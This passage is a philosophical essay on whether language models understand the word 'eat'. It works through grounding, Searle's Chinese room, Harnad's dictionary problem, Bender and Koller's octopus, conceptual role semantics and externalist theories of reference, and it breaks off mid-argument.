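# Whether language models understand the word "eat": concepts, grounding and wanting food

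## The claim about eating and the terms it uses

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether language models understand the words they produce. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, train further on human feedback and on tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models. The verb "eat" is a useful test case because animals ate long before anyone had a word for it. A hungry dog smells the food in its bowl, wants it and eats it, and if someone moves the bowl, the dog goes after it. A chatbot can explain how saliva begins to break down starch and how the small intestine absorbs the sugar, but it has never been hungry or swallowed anything. This difference can make it seem that the dog has a connection to eating itself, while the chatbot is connected only to talk about eating.

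### The argument

Spelled out, the thought runs like this:

1. An agent that wants food and acts to get it has inner states connected with eating itself.
2. Understanding the word "eat" requires a concept connected with eating in that way.
3. A machine trained only on text has no such concept.
4. So a machine trained only on text does not understand "eat".

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 gives "in that way" its meaning by pointing to a case where the connection seems plain. It leaves open whether the dog understands any word. A reader could also accept premise 1 and reject premise 2, because the fact that a dog has such a connection doesn't show that nobody can understand "eat" without one.

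The argument combines claims held by different writers. The idea behind premise 1 appears in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026), which describes organisms as continually perceiving and acting to stay alive and satisfy their needs. According to the paper, a working grasp of the physical and social world comes first in human evolution and childhood, and language builds on it.

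*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) comes closest to stating premise 2. It explains that words like "hungry" and "chair" are meaningful to its author through experience, which took a body that can perceive and act. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, supports premises 2 and 3 together. He holds that ChatGPT lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, which would connect its words to the things they refer to through its own senses and movements. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. According to Millière and Buckner in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Bender and Koller hold that nobody can learn meaning from linguistic form alone, so a model trained only on form can't grasp meaning at all.

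The conclusion also has recent defenders. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) offers what it calls a semi-formal proof that these models cannot understand their own dialogues, and compares them to a person trying to learn a language only by listening to the radio. The *Primer* makes a much weaker claim than this conclusion. It accepts that models can "understand" language abstractly, with the word in scare quotes, but says they are at a disadvantage with the deeper meanings of words.

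### How developers train a language model

Text enters a model as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the preceding tokens to compute a probability for every possible next token. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe how training compares the prediction with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's parameters (the strengths of its internal connections) to make that token more probable in that context and the others less probable. If the text reads "The dog was hungry, so it began to eat", the adjustment makes "eat" more probable after words like those. Over many adjustments, tokens that appear in similar contexts acquire vectors that lie close together, so the vector for "eat" should be near those for "devour" and "dine".

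Developers call this stage pretraining. Its objective, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write it in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, is to make the following sum as large as possible:

L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the prediction draws on, and Θ is the set of parameters. If the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.05 in the sentence about the dog, that token adds about −3.0 to the sum (using natural logarithms); at a probability of 0.6 it adds about −0.5. Premise 3 is attractive because the sum depends only on which tokens follow which, and nothing in the formula concerns food.

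Pretraining can use trillions of tokens, but it produces a general predictor that is not yet very useful for answering questions. Developers then finetune the model on smaller, chosen datasets, such as instructions paired with good responses. Preference tuning comes next. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, such as two explanations of digestion. Developers train a separate "reward model" to predict these preferences, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics or programming, an automatic checker can replace the human judges. The model produces several answers, and the checker rewards the correct ones and penalizes the others.

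So training involves more than reading, even for a model whose only input is text. This weakens the radio comparison in *Large Language Models Understanding*, which depends on training consisting only of reading. Feedback from people who eat, and who know when an answer about eating is wrong, gives the model at least one more link to the world. It may not be the right kind of link, because the feedback reaches the model as numbers.

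The phrase "trained only on text" no longer fits most leading models. In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière already listed GPT-4 among models trained on images as well as text. Van Duijn and colleagues use "LLM" (large language model) both for language-only systems and for those that also process images and commands to software tools, and they note the difference where it matters. In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that the models have become more multimodal, meaning that their training also covers images, sound or video, and that they are more often part of systems that use tools. The post also describes robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that are trained on images, language and records of bodily position and movement.

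Text-only models still matter for the argument because premise 3 is strongest for them. If a text-only model understood "eat", models with more varied training probably would too. If it didn't, we would still need to find out whether pictures of meals, human feedback or a robot's arm could supply what it lacked.

### Concept, reference and understanding

Margolis and Laurence (2023), in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Concepts*, describe concepts as the building blocks of thoughts, and therefore as crucial to how people categorize things, draw inferences, remember, learn and decide. They regard this as relatively uncontroversial, but people still dispute what sort of thing a concept is. The default view in cognitive science, they explain, is that concepts are mental representations, which are inner symbols or states that stand for something. On this view, the belief that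 Dave is taller than Cathy has parts that stand for Dave, Cathy and being taller, and the same parts can appear in other beliefs.

A concept of eating, then, is a mental representation that lets its owner think about eating in many different thoughts: that the cat has eaten, that whales eat krill, that one shouldn't eat before an operation. This asks more of the dog than premise 1 does. An inner state that arises only when food is in the bowl, and leads only to eating it, would be connected with eating and would still fall short of a concept, since its owner could do nothing else with it. (Some philosophers treat concepts as abilities instead. For them the dog's knack of telling food from a chew toy may already count for something.)

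Reference is the relation between a word or inner state and the thing in the world it is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière loosely describe it as "hooking onto" the world. The name "Paris" refers to the city, and arguably a map of Paris does too. "Eat" refers to an activity. The word printed in a cookbook also refers to eating, but only because people write and read cookbooks. The dispute over language models is about whether their states and outputs could refer to anything without such help from an interpreter.

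Reference also differs from knowledge. A child who believes that spinach turns straight into muscle has a false belief, but it is still about eating. Likewise, the chatbot's excellent account of the small intestine doesn't settle whether anything inside the chatbot is about eating.

Understanding is the hardest of the three terms to define. Millière and Buckner drop the word to avoid merely verbal disputes. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, uses it for comprehending, and perhaps producing, texts in their linguistic context. He also adopts a stricter condition from the philosopher Patrick Butlin, that to understand a human language, a machine must have concepts that refer to the same things as at least some of that language's common words.

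The definition of understanding used in the argument about eating shouldn't decide the argument in advance. On a neutral definition, understanding "eat" means using the word and responding to it by means of a concept of eating. Butlin's condition, applied to this word, adds that the concept must refer to eating. Premise 2 adds that the concept must also be connected with eating in the way a hungry animal's states are. People who agree on every fact about a chatbot can still disagree about how many of these conditions to impose.

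Meeting the condition on reference might not be enough, either. Coelho Mollo and Millière insist that a system can have internal states with content, meaning states that are about something, without having a mind or understanding language. So if premise 3 were false, that would remove one reason to deny that a language model understands "eat", but it wouldn't show that the model does understand it.

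### Five senses of "grounding"

"Grounding", the usual term in writing on this subject, here means whatever connects a word or inner state to something other than more words. People also use the term more loosely, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses, one of which involves only connections within language. Their examples are mainly dogs, footballs and bachelors; the examples below apply the same distinctions to "eat".

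| Sense | What it connects | An example with "eat" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing in the world it is about | The word, or an inner state, and the activity of eating |
| Sensorimotor | A word or concept and representations of perception and movement in the same system | "Eat" and the taste of bread, the feel of chewing, the hand going to the mouth |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Eat" and "food"; the step from "she ate the soup" to "she swallowed something" |
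| Communicative | One speaker's interpretation and another's | A nurse says not to eat before surgery, the patient asks whether chewing gum counts, and they settle it |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | A chatbot looks up "eat" in a nutrition database before it answers |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue by elimination that referential grounding comes first. Linking "eat" to a stored taste of bread links one representation to another, and something must still make the stored taste a taste *of bread*. Linking "eat" to "food" and "swallow" places it in a network of words, but indefinitely many networks are internally coherent, so coherence alone can't pick out the one that fits the actual world. The nurse and the patient can adjust what they mean by "eat" only if each already means something by it, and the entries in a nutrition database also need to get their meaning from somewhere.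 None of these links takes the system beyond its own representations, a predicament Harnad illustrated with someone trying to learn Chinese from an all-Chinese dictionary.

Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to separate sensorimotor grounding from referential grounding, the two senses of grounding that people most often confuse. Scientists fit millions of people at birth with an implant, the "sensorigraph", that records everything they sense and every movement they make. A neural network then trains on the recordings by predicting the next few seconds from the preceding ones. The network would have excellent sensorimotor grounding, because it would link the word "eat" to the look, taste and muscular effort of countless meals. But it would have learned from records of people's dealings with food, much as a language model learns from people's sentences. Coelho Mollo and Millière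 conclude that sensorimotor grounding doesn't by itself bring referential grounding.

The example shows that the two are different, but it shows less about creatures that eat. Harnad requires *direct* sensorimotor grounding, and he could answer that recordings of other people eating don't provide it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that only referential grounding connects directly to things in the world, but argues that how language models could get it is still an unsolved problem.

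### Positions on whether language models understand

Søgaard's survey sorts the published views by the kind of meaning they grant to language models. Inferential semantics concerns relations between pieces of text, such as the step from "ate" to "swallowed". Referential semantics concerns relations between words and the world. Views that grant reference differ further over its source, which may lie in the model's internal organization or in the people and texts it has learned from. Søgaard finds five positions with defenders and adds a sixth:

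- Syntax only. Models handle patterns of word forms and nothing more: John Searle, Bender and Koller, Landgrebe and Smith.
- Inference without reference: Rapaport, Piantadosi and Hill, Baggio and Murphy.
- Inference, plus reference through internal structure that mirrors the structure of the world: Søgaard's own earlier work, Pavlick, Lyre.
- Inference, plus reference inherited through chains of communication with human speakers: Cappelen and Dever, Mandelkern and Linzen, Lederman and Mahowald, Koch.
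- Inference for all models, with reference only for chatbots that have learned from human feedback: Butlin, Coelho Mollo and Millière.
- Inference, plus reference from internal structure and human speakers together: Søgaard in 2025.

Some of these placements are rough. Søgaard suspects that people who say "syntax only" mostly mean inference without reference, since models plainly draw inferences that they can't have memorized. He also concedes that Lederman and Mahowald are arguably agnostic about understanding. Pavlick's view looks more cautious in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), which reports her as holding that objections based on missing grounding are premature until researchers have characterized the models' representations. This is a weaker claim than saying that the models refer. Lyre, by contrast, maintains in *Understanding AI* (2024) that language models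 already understand the language they generate, "at least in an elementary sense".

In the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can achieve referential grounding without images or a body. In a blog post, they tentatively suggest that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, which they find most plausible in narrow, rule-bound domains such as board games. Eating is not such a domain, so applying the suggestion to "eat" would require further argument.

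### Which premise each notion bears on

"Connected" in premise 1 could have any of the five senses of grounding, and the argument is valid only if the word has the same sense throughout.

On the sensorimotor reading, premise 1 is easy to grant for a dog, and premise 3 is close to true by definition for a text-only model, which has no senses or limbs. The argument therefore depends on premise 2, and the questions about bodily need and the experience of eating bear on that premise.

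On the referential reading, premise 2 becomes more plausible, since understanding "eat" would seem to require a concept that is about eating. But premise 3 now needs an argument, because on several of Søgaard's positions text or human speakers can supply reference. Premise 1 also needs an argument, because something has to make the dog's state about eating rather than about the bowl or the smell of meat. The notions of wanting and of biological function (what a state is *for*) are attempts to explain what does this. Function also bears on premise 3, since Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can give a model's states a function of the required kind.

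Language models handle inferences between sentences so well that premise 3 is hard to defend on the relational reading. Inference therefore matters mainly to premise 2. Piantadosi and Hill hold that meaning comes from conceptual role, the pattern of inferences and associations that links a concept to other concepts. They can accept that a text-only model has no direct connection with eating and still deny that grasping important parts of the word's meaning requires one.

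Communicative and epistemic grounding fit the argument badly, because a chatbot that asks what its user means and looks up facts about digestion has more of both than the dog does.

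## Whether knowing how "eat" relates to other words is enough

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) uses two stories to describe a kind of program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale developed in the 1970s. In the first, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it comes badly burnt, and he storms out without paying. In the second, he is delighted with his hamburger and leaves a big tip. Neither story says whether he ate it, but almost everyone answers that he didn't in the first and did in the second. The program could answer both questions much as a person would.

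The program relied on what Schank's team called a script, a stored outline of what normally happens in a situation. In a restaurant, the customer sits down, orders, receives the food, eats it, pays and leaves. Roughly speaking, the program matched the sentences of a story against these steps. If the customer liked his hamburger, tipped and paid, the story contained the steps before and after eating, so the program filled in the missing step and answered that he had eaten it. If he left in a rage without paying, the story departed from the normal sequence, so the program answered that he had not.

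A language model learns far more from text about how "eat" relates to words like "order", "burnt" and "tip" than anyone could write into a script, but this is arguably the same sort of information that a script contains. Searle argued that no amount of it could be enough for understanding.

### The Chinese room

Searle tested the claim that such a program understands stories by asking what it would be like to do the program's work himself. He imagines sitting alone in a locked room. He reads English but no Chinese, and to him Chinese writing is just squiggles. People outside give him three batches of it:

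1. a large batch of Chinese writing;
2. a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in batch 1;
3. a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back.

The rules identify symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the first batch of symbols a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call the rules a "program" and the symbols the man hands back "answers", but he knows none of this. One of the shapes could be 吃, the character for "eat", and the symbols he hands back could mean that the man in the story didn't eat his hamburger.

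Eventually, his answers in Chinese look as good to the people outside as a native speaker's. They look just as good as his answers to questions about English stories, which he understands. Yet he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese stories, even though he is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

The man in Searle's Chinese room knows what eating is, but the rules he follows don't link that concept to 吃, the Chinese word for "eat". On Searle's account, Schank's computer has the rules but no concept of eating to link to the word.

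Searle said that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's programs, and Coelho Mollo and Millière note that he aimed it at neural networks too. A person could in principle work out a language model's next token with pencil and paper, by multiplying and adding its parameters, without learning anything about food.

Researchers at Berkeley gave Searle what he called the systems reply. They agreed that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but said he is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system does understand. Searle answers by having the man memorize everything, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still understands no Chinese.

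A defender of the reply can say that the man now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, that have little to do with each other. Searle responds that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers and that the stories are about eating them, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He adds that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that its answers are good, and the original question was whether good answers are enough.

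That is a fair complaint, but Searle also assumes something he needs to show. His step from the man to everything inside the man works only if the man would notice any understanding that the memorized rules produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a thought experiment by Cole that casts doubt on such steps between parts and wholes. If each of someone's neurons were conscious and thought only in Chinese, together they might still produce a person who understood English and no Chinese. So the room shows that following the rules doesn't give the *rule-follower* an understanding of 吃. It is less clear that nothing else in the room could have one. (Another reply, which puts the program inside a robot with sensors and limbs, adds more than relations between symbols.)

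### Learning a language from a dictionary

In 1990 Stevan Harnad described more specifically what the symbols lack. He imagined a learner with only an all-Chinese dictionary, who looks up 吃 ("eat") and finds more Chinese characters, then looks those up and finds still more. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes the hardest version, in which the learner has no first language. An English speaker might guess that 吃 is a common verb and compare its uses with those of English verbs, but this learner has no other language to compare it with.

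Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He asked how symbols could have a meaning intrinsic to the system that uses them, rather than one "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). He thought the problem was solvable, but some symbols would have to connect to representations that aren't symbols, such as copies of how things look or taste, or detectors for the features that members of a category share. A detector for eating would have to respond to a dog eating from its bowl and a child eating a sandwich, but not to someone chewing gum. Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that Harnad raised the problem only for symbolic AI, meaning programs like Schank's, and that he looked to neural networks for part of the solution.

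In *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), Blondin Massé, Chicoisne, Harnad and colleagues turned the question of how many words need a connection of this kind into a mathematical problem. They treat a dictionary as a network with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. A learner starts with a set of known words, adds every word whose definition contains only known words, and repeats this until there are no more words to add. If the learner reaches the whole dictionary this way, the starting words are a *grounding set*.

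Their demonstration dictionary has 15 words with crude definitions. "Fruit" means "eatable thing", and "eatable" means "good". A learner who starts with "bad", "light", "not" and "thing" can work out "dark" and "good" in the first round, "eatable" in the second and "fruit" in the third. The learner then can't work out "color", because its definition is "dark or light" and "or" is unknown. Adding "or" to the starting words makes the rest learnable, so five words are enough.

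The same method works for four words about eating, if we suppose that the learner already knows every other word in the definitions.

| Word | Definition | Which of the four it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| eat | to swallow food | swallow, food |
| food | something to eat | eat |
| swallow | to take in through the mouth | mouth |
| mouth | an opening for eating | eat |

A learner who knows none of the four words can't learn any of them from their definitions, because the definitions are circular. "Eat" and "food" define each other. In a longer circle, "mouth" is defined using "eat", "swallow" using "mouth", and "eat" using "swallow". "Eat" is in both circles, and someone who knows it can work out "food" and "mouth", and then "swallow". Someone who knows only "food" still can't work out the three words in the longer circle. But a learner who starts with "food" and "mouth" can work out "swallow"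 and then "eat", so "eat" itself can be learned from a definition. Blondin Massé and colleagues prove that, in general, a set of words is a grounding set exactly when it contains at least one word from every circle.

Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, so probably no method can do it quickly for every large network. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, made the task manageable for real dictionaries by repeatedly removing every word that appears in no remaining definition. In four English dictionaries, with between 47,000 and 248,000 words, this left a "Kernel" of 7 to 12 percent of the words. People tend to learn Kernel words younger and use them more often than the rest. The smallest grounding set was about 1 percent of the dictionary, which would be roughly 700 words for the 69,000-word Longman dictionary.

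The figure depends on strong simplifications. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used only the first meaning of each word, a restriction that *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding* (2025) also points out. They also ignored grammar and word order, so "a fish that eats birds" and "a bird that eats fish" would count as the same definition.

Every dictionary has a huge number of smallest grounding sets, so "eat" doesn't have to be among the words a learner starts with. On Harnad's own account, a person could therefore understand "eat" without a direct sensorimotor connection to eating, if enough other words had one. (Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues make an exception for words for new sensations, such as "acetic", which a learner has to smell.) That possibility counts against premise 2, which requires the concept of eating itself to have the hungry animal's kind of connection. It gives less support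 for rejecting premise 3, because a text-only model starts with no words that have a sensorimotor connection.

Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the starting words must get their meaning through the senses. The proof also covers only learning from definitions, while language models learn from how people use "eat" in vast numbers of sentences.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

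Bender and Koller's 2020 thought experiment is about learning language from use. In Gubelmann's retelling (*Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, 2024), two castaways, A and B, live alone on separate islands and talk over a telegraph cable. A hyperintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding patterns, and over time it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

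The octopus might keep up a conversation about dinner for a long time. But one day a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail to help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks. It has received only form, the observable signals of language, and meaning requires a relation between those signals and something outside language.

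An octopus hunts and eats crabs, so it has whatever connection with eating a hungry animal has. It may therefore have a concept of eating, but like the man in the Chinese room, it has no way to tell that the word "eat" goes with that concept.

The bear attack is a poor test of understanding. Gubelmann cites Sahlgren and Carlsson's observation that most people couldn't give A useful advice either, and nobody doubts that they understand English. He then adds two more islanders, C and D, expert bear fighters who talk about nothing else. An octopus that had listened to them for long enough could help A, even though it had never had contact with a stick. So a failure to help would show only that the octopus hadn't heard the relevant conversations. Bender and Koller can still insist that its words mean nothing however well it uses them, but the bear story no longer supports that claim.

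Bender and Koller point out that the octopus couldn't pick out a word's referent from a set of physical objects. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call this an "insane standard", since a person can be completely wrong about who the logician Gödel was and still use "Gödel" to refer to him. Their reply depends on the idea that a speaker's words can refer to things through the speaker's links to other speakers.

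### Meaning as a pattern of inferences

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) give a more radical reply. They accept that the octopus has a gap in its knowledge of coconuts and sticks, but deny that reference gives words their meaning. People can think about a perpetual motion machine, though none can exist for the term to refer to. Even with ordinary objects, reference seems to come after meaning. If a country issued postage stamps made of glass or larger than a house, we would recognize them as stamps without having considered such cases before, because we rely on how stamps relate to paying, letters and delivery.

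Many spiders turn their prey to liquid before sucking it up, and some whales use plates in their mouths to strain krill from seawater. Neither looks like a person eating a sandwich, but we call all three eating because each animal is taking in food that keeps it alive.

Piantadosi and Hill conclude that meaning comes mainly from conceptual role. They use an example from physics, the equation f = ma, which states how force, mass and acceleration are related without quite defining any of them. People can think with the equation even if they have little idea what force ultimately is. Part of the conceptual role of "eat" is what follows from sentences that contain the word.

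| From "Ana ate the soup" | Does it follow? |
|---|---|
| Ana ate something. | Yes |
| Ana swallowed something. | Yes |
| There was soup before Ana ate. | Yes |
| Ana used a spoon. | Probably, but she may have drunk from the bowl |
| Ana was less hungry afterwards. | Probably, but it may have been a very small bowl |
| Ana was hungry. | No, she may have been polite |
| Ana liked the soup. | No |
| Ana chewed. | No, it may have been clear broth |
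| Nobody has touched the soup. | No, the sentence rules this out |

Someone who could draw all these inferences would have little trouble with the burnt hamburger. They would also need to know when the inferences don't hold. "The acid ate the metal" implies that there is now less metal, but not that the acid swallowed any of it.

Piantadosi and Hill say that a model could learn such a role from text, because people's concepts shaped the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produces those movements. It follows that nobody can tell what a model means just by looking at its training data or its objective. To find out whether it has a concept of eating, researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

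In 2022 they limited their claim, saying that models still lacked knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's words, and that a body and senses like ours might lead to the richest understanding. But they see understanding as a matter of degree. "Water" meant something before anyone knew about H₂O, and the discovery enriched an existing concept. On this view, a text-only model could have a good part of the concept of eating without having all of it.

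### When two activities share a pattern

Piantadosi and Hill also claim that having the right relations between concepts lets a thinker determine what a word refers to. This is the easiest part of their case to attack. If we replace "eat" with "breathe", "food" with "air", "swallow" with "inhale" and "mouth" with "nose", the four definitions above become "to breathe is to inhale air", "air is something to breathe", "to inhale is to take in through the nose" and "the nose is an opening for breathing". The arrows between the words stay the same, so a learner who had only the arrows couldn't tell whether they were about eating or breathing.

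One reply is that four words are too few to tell "eat" from "breathe". In English as a whole, the two verbs have very different neighbors, since people cook food but not air, and can go a day without eating but not without breathing. As evidence that real languages have distinctive patterns, Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Lample and colleagues, who aligned the word vectors of models trained on different languages well enough to translate between them, without being told which words matched. The French verb "manger" should therefore end up near "eat" rather than "breathe", purely because of its place among other French words.

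The relations between "eat" and other words rule out breathing as its meaning, but they connect text only with other text. Suppose the inhabitants of a distant planet did something quite unlike eating, but every sentence they wrote about it had the same pattern as one of ours. A model trained on their writing would have the same internal relations as a model trained on English, even though their verb would not be about eating. More sentences couldn't distinguish the two verbs, because those sentences would match too.

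A defender may doubt that such a planet is possible. If its inhabitants take in something that keeps them alive, and look for more when they run out, perhaps they are eating, as the spider is. But this reply works only if their words for "take in" and "alive" mean what ours do, and the objection applies to those words too.

Piantadosi and Hill can give a better answer, because they treat reference as one optional part of conceptual role, and a role can include links to perception. They cite work by Patel and Pavlick in which language models needed only a few grounded examples to align the structure they had learned from text with the real structure. That suggests text can supply most of the structure. The grounded examples tie it to one part of the world rather than another. Conceptual role theory thus makes a strong case that a text-only model can know much of what people know about eating.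 But if a word's role consists only of its relations to other words, the theory doesn't explain why that knowledge is about eating.

### Arguments that the problem does not arise

Gubelmann thinks the grounding problem arises only for people who believe that words get their meaning by mapping onto things. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein and Robert Brandom, he holds instead that meaning comes from the norms of a community, which make some uses of a word correct and others incorrect. If a child says that she "ate" her milk, an adult may tell her that she drank it. A language model can infer such norms from the patterns they leave in text.

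Gubelmann also argues that a model contains nothing that needs grounding. Harnad was responding to the theory that people think in an inner code, the "language of thought", whose symbols would need a connection to the world. The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed this theory to explain why people can think endlessly many new thoughts and combine them systematically. Gubelmann says language models work by statistics over vectors, and that we have no good reason to think they have inner symbols.

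The point about norms explains how the word "eat" has a meaning in English. But 吃 has a meaning in Chinese in the same way, and the man in the Chinese room doesn't understand it. Gubelmann leaves open whether language models can understand meaning. His point about symbols rests on his 2024 judgment that no solid evidence showed models to think productively and systematically in Fodor's sense, and he grants that decisive evidence for inner symbols would reopen the question. So the better models become at systematic reasoning, the more reason there is to think that they face the grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the problem without relying on inner symbols. They ask what makes any internal state that is supposedly about eating, whether a symbol or a vector, actually about eating.

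Cappelen and Dever turn the usual argument around. Critics start from a condition on understanding, such as grounding, and conclude that ChatGPT doesn't understand language because it fails the condition. Cappelen and Dever start from what ChatGPT does:

1. ChatGPT can use language to talk about the world.
2. If it can do that, it meets whatever conditions talking about the world requires.
3. So it meets those conditions.

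Cappelen and Dever base the first premise on observation. Someone asks ChatGPT whether it is safe to eat raw kidney beans, and ChatGPT answers that it isn't. We are surer that people can use "Paris" to talk about Paris than we are of any theory of reference, so a theory has to fit that fact. Cappelen and Dever want theories to fit what we observe ChatGPT doing in the same way. They say that a few theorists' reactions to thought experiments about an octopus or a man in a room count for nothing against billions of real conversations.

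Cappelen and Dever are right that we shouldn't give up a plain fact for the sake of a disputed theory. But while both sides accept the fact about human speakers, they disagree about whether it holds for ChatGPT. The people outside Searle's room would also report that someone inside had answered their question about the hamburger, and they would be wrong about the man, however many of them there were. Cappelen and Dever give a long defense of taking such observations at face value, and their reversed argument is only as strong as that defense.

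### Getting around the problem with other people's words

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) think that the grounding problem is real and that language models get around it without solving it. Models learn from text written by people who have eaten, and whose words were already connected to eating through perception, action and the practice of giving reasons for what they say. A model learns the patterns this connection left in the text and often produces what such a person would have written.

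Floridi and colleagues use set notation to say when this works. Let h be the situation of someone with a question. P_human(h) is the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(h) is the set of claims that a human reader finds in the model's output. The output is sound when

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

which means that every claim in the output is also one that the well-informed person could have drawn. Suppose that the question is about raw kidney beans. Reliable sources support the claims that the raw beans contain a toxin and that proper boiling destroys it. An answer with just those claims is sound. If the model adds that a long soak is enough, one claim falls outside the human set and the answer counts as a hallucination.

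Their diagram of the human side also has an arrow for experience, running directly from the person to the world, but the model's side has no such arrow. They base their replies to the other positions on this difference. Against Piantadosi and Hill, they say that human conceptual roles rest on sensorimotor experience and social norms, so a copy of the pattern isn't the same as those roles. Against Gubelmann, they distinguish taking part in a practice, which means making commitments and having to answer for them, from being a tool that people use within it.

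The diagram shows this difference but doesn't prove it. Floridi and colleagues leave out the experience arrow because they already hold that a model reaches the world only through human representations. They count images, such as a photograph of a meal, among those representations. Cappelen and Dever reply to this sort of objection that people also reach the world through intermediaries, such as their sense organs. They add that they can talk about the Tianzi mountains in China even though they have never been there.

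The example of the Tianzi mountains isn't quite parallel to a text-only model's case, because people who read about the mountains have seen hills and climbed stairs. They already have some grounded words, much like a dictionary reader who starts with a grounding set. A text-only model starts with none, and all its links to eating pass through words that other people wrote. Floridi and colleagues conclude that it inherits those people's grounding without possessing any ("inheritance is not possession"). That is plainly true of feeling full, which nobody can get from another person's words. It is less obviously true of reference, because people routinely learn names from one another and use them to talk about things they have never encountered.

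## Whether a model's word "eat" refers to eating because speakers' words do

Marta has never seen a durian, a spiky, smelly fruit from Southeast Asia. She has seen the word once, in a magazine that wrongly called the durian the largest fruit that grows on trees. (The largest is the jackfruit.) If she repeats this to a friend, she says something false about durians, not something true about jackfruit, even though her only belief about durians is true of jackfruit. And if she orders a durian and the greengrocer hands her a jackfruit, he has given her the wrong fruit.

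Marta's word refers to durians because she learned it from other people, some of whom grow, sell and eat them. Externalism is the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on its history and surroundings, not only on what is in the person's head. If Marta's word can refer to durians because of how other people use it, perhaps a language model's word "eat" can refer to eating because of how the people who wrote its training text use it.

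### How people borrow reference

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam says he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees are the same. Yet his word "elm" still refers to elms and his word "beech" to beeches. He explains this by a division of linguistic labor. For example, many people wear gold rings but rely on the few who can test whether a ring is really gold. He compares some words to a steamship, which needs a crew, rather than a hammer, which one person can use.

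His best-known example, which doesn't involve experts, is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical formula, XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, and in 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth and has a double on Twin Earth with the same thoughts and feelings. Yet Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O, and his double's refers to XYZ. The difference can't come from their minds, which are alike. Putnam argues that "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff around the speaker, which is different on each planet.

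Saul Kripke described how names pass from person to person. Parents name a baby, other people learn the name from them, and still others learn it from those people. Someone at the far end of the chain can refer to the person named without knowing much about them. Kripke added that whoever learns a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they heard it from.

Tyler Burge extended externalism from words to thoughts. In 1979 he described a patient who believes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, so the patient is wrong, and he accepts his doctor's correction. Burge then imagined the same man in a community where people also use "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh. There he would be right, because he would be thinking about a different, broader condition. So other people's use of a word can help determine what someone is thinking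 about. This matters for "eat" because understanding the word requires a concept of eating.

### The argument that models' words may refer

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply externalism to language models. They imagine some ants whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Meanwhile Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence as a text message. It was Gödel who proved this, and Luke's only information about Peano comes from an article consisting of that one false sentence. But Luke has said something about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen ask which of the two a model resembles when it produces the sentence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

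1. Luke's word refers to Peano, although Luke has never met him, has no correct information about him and couldn't tell him from Gödel.
2. So a speaker can refer to something without experience of it, knowledge about it or the ability to recognize it.
3. What Luke has and the ants lack is membership of a community whose use of "Peano" leads back to Peano.
4. The text that a model learns from is made of words with histories of this kind.
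5. So if the model belongs to the community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano.

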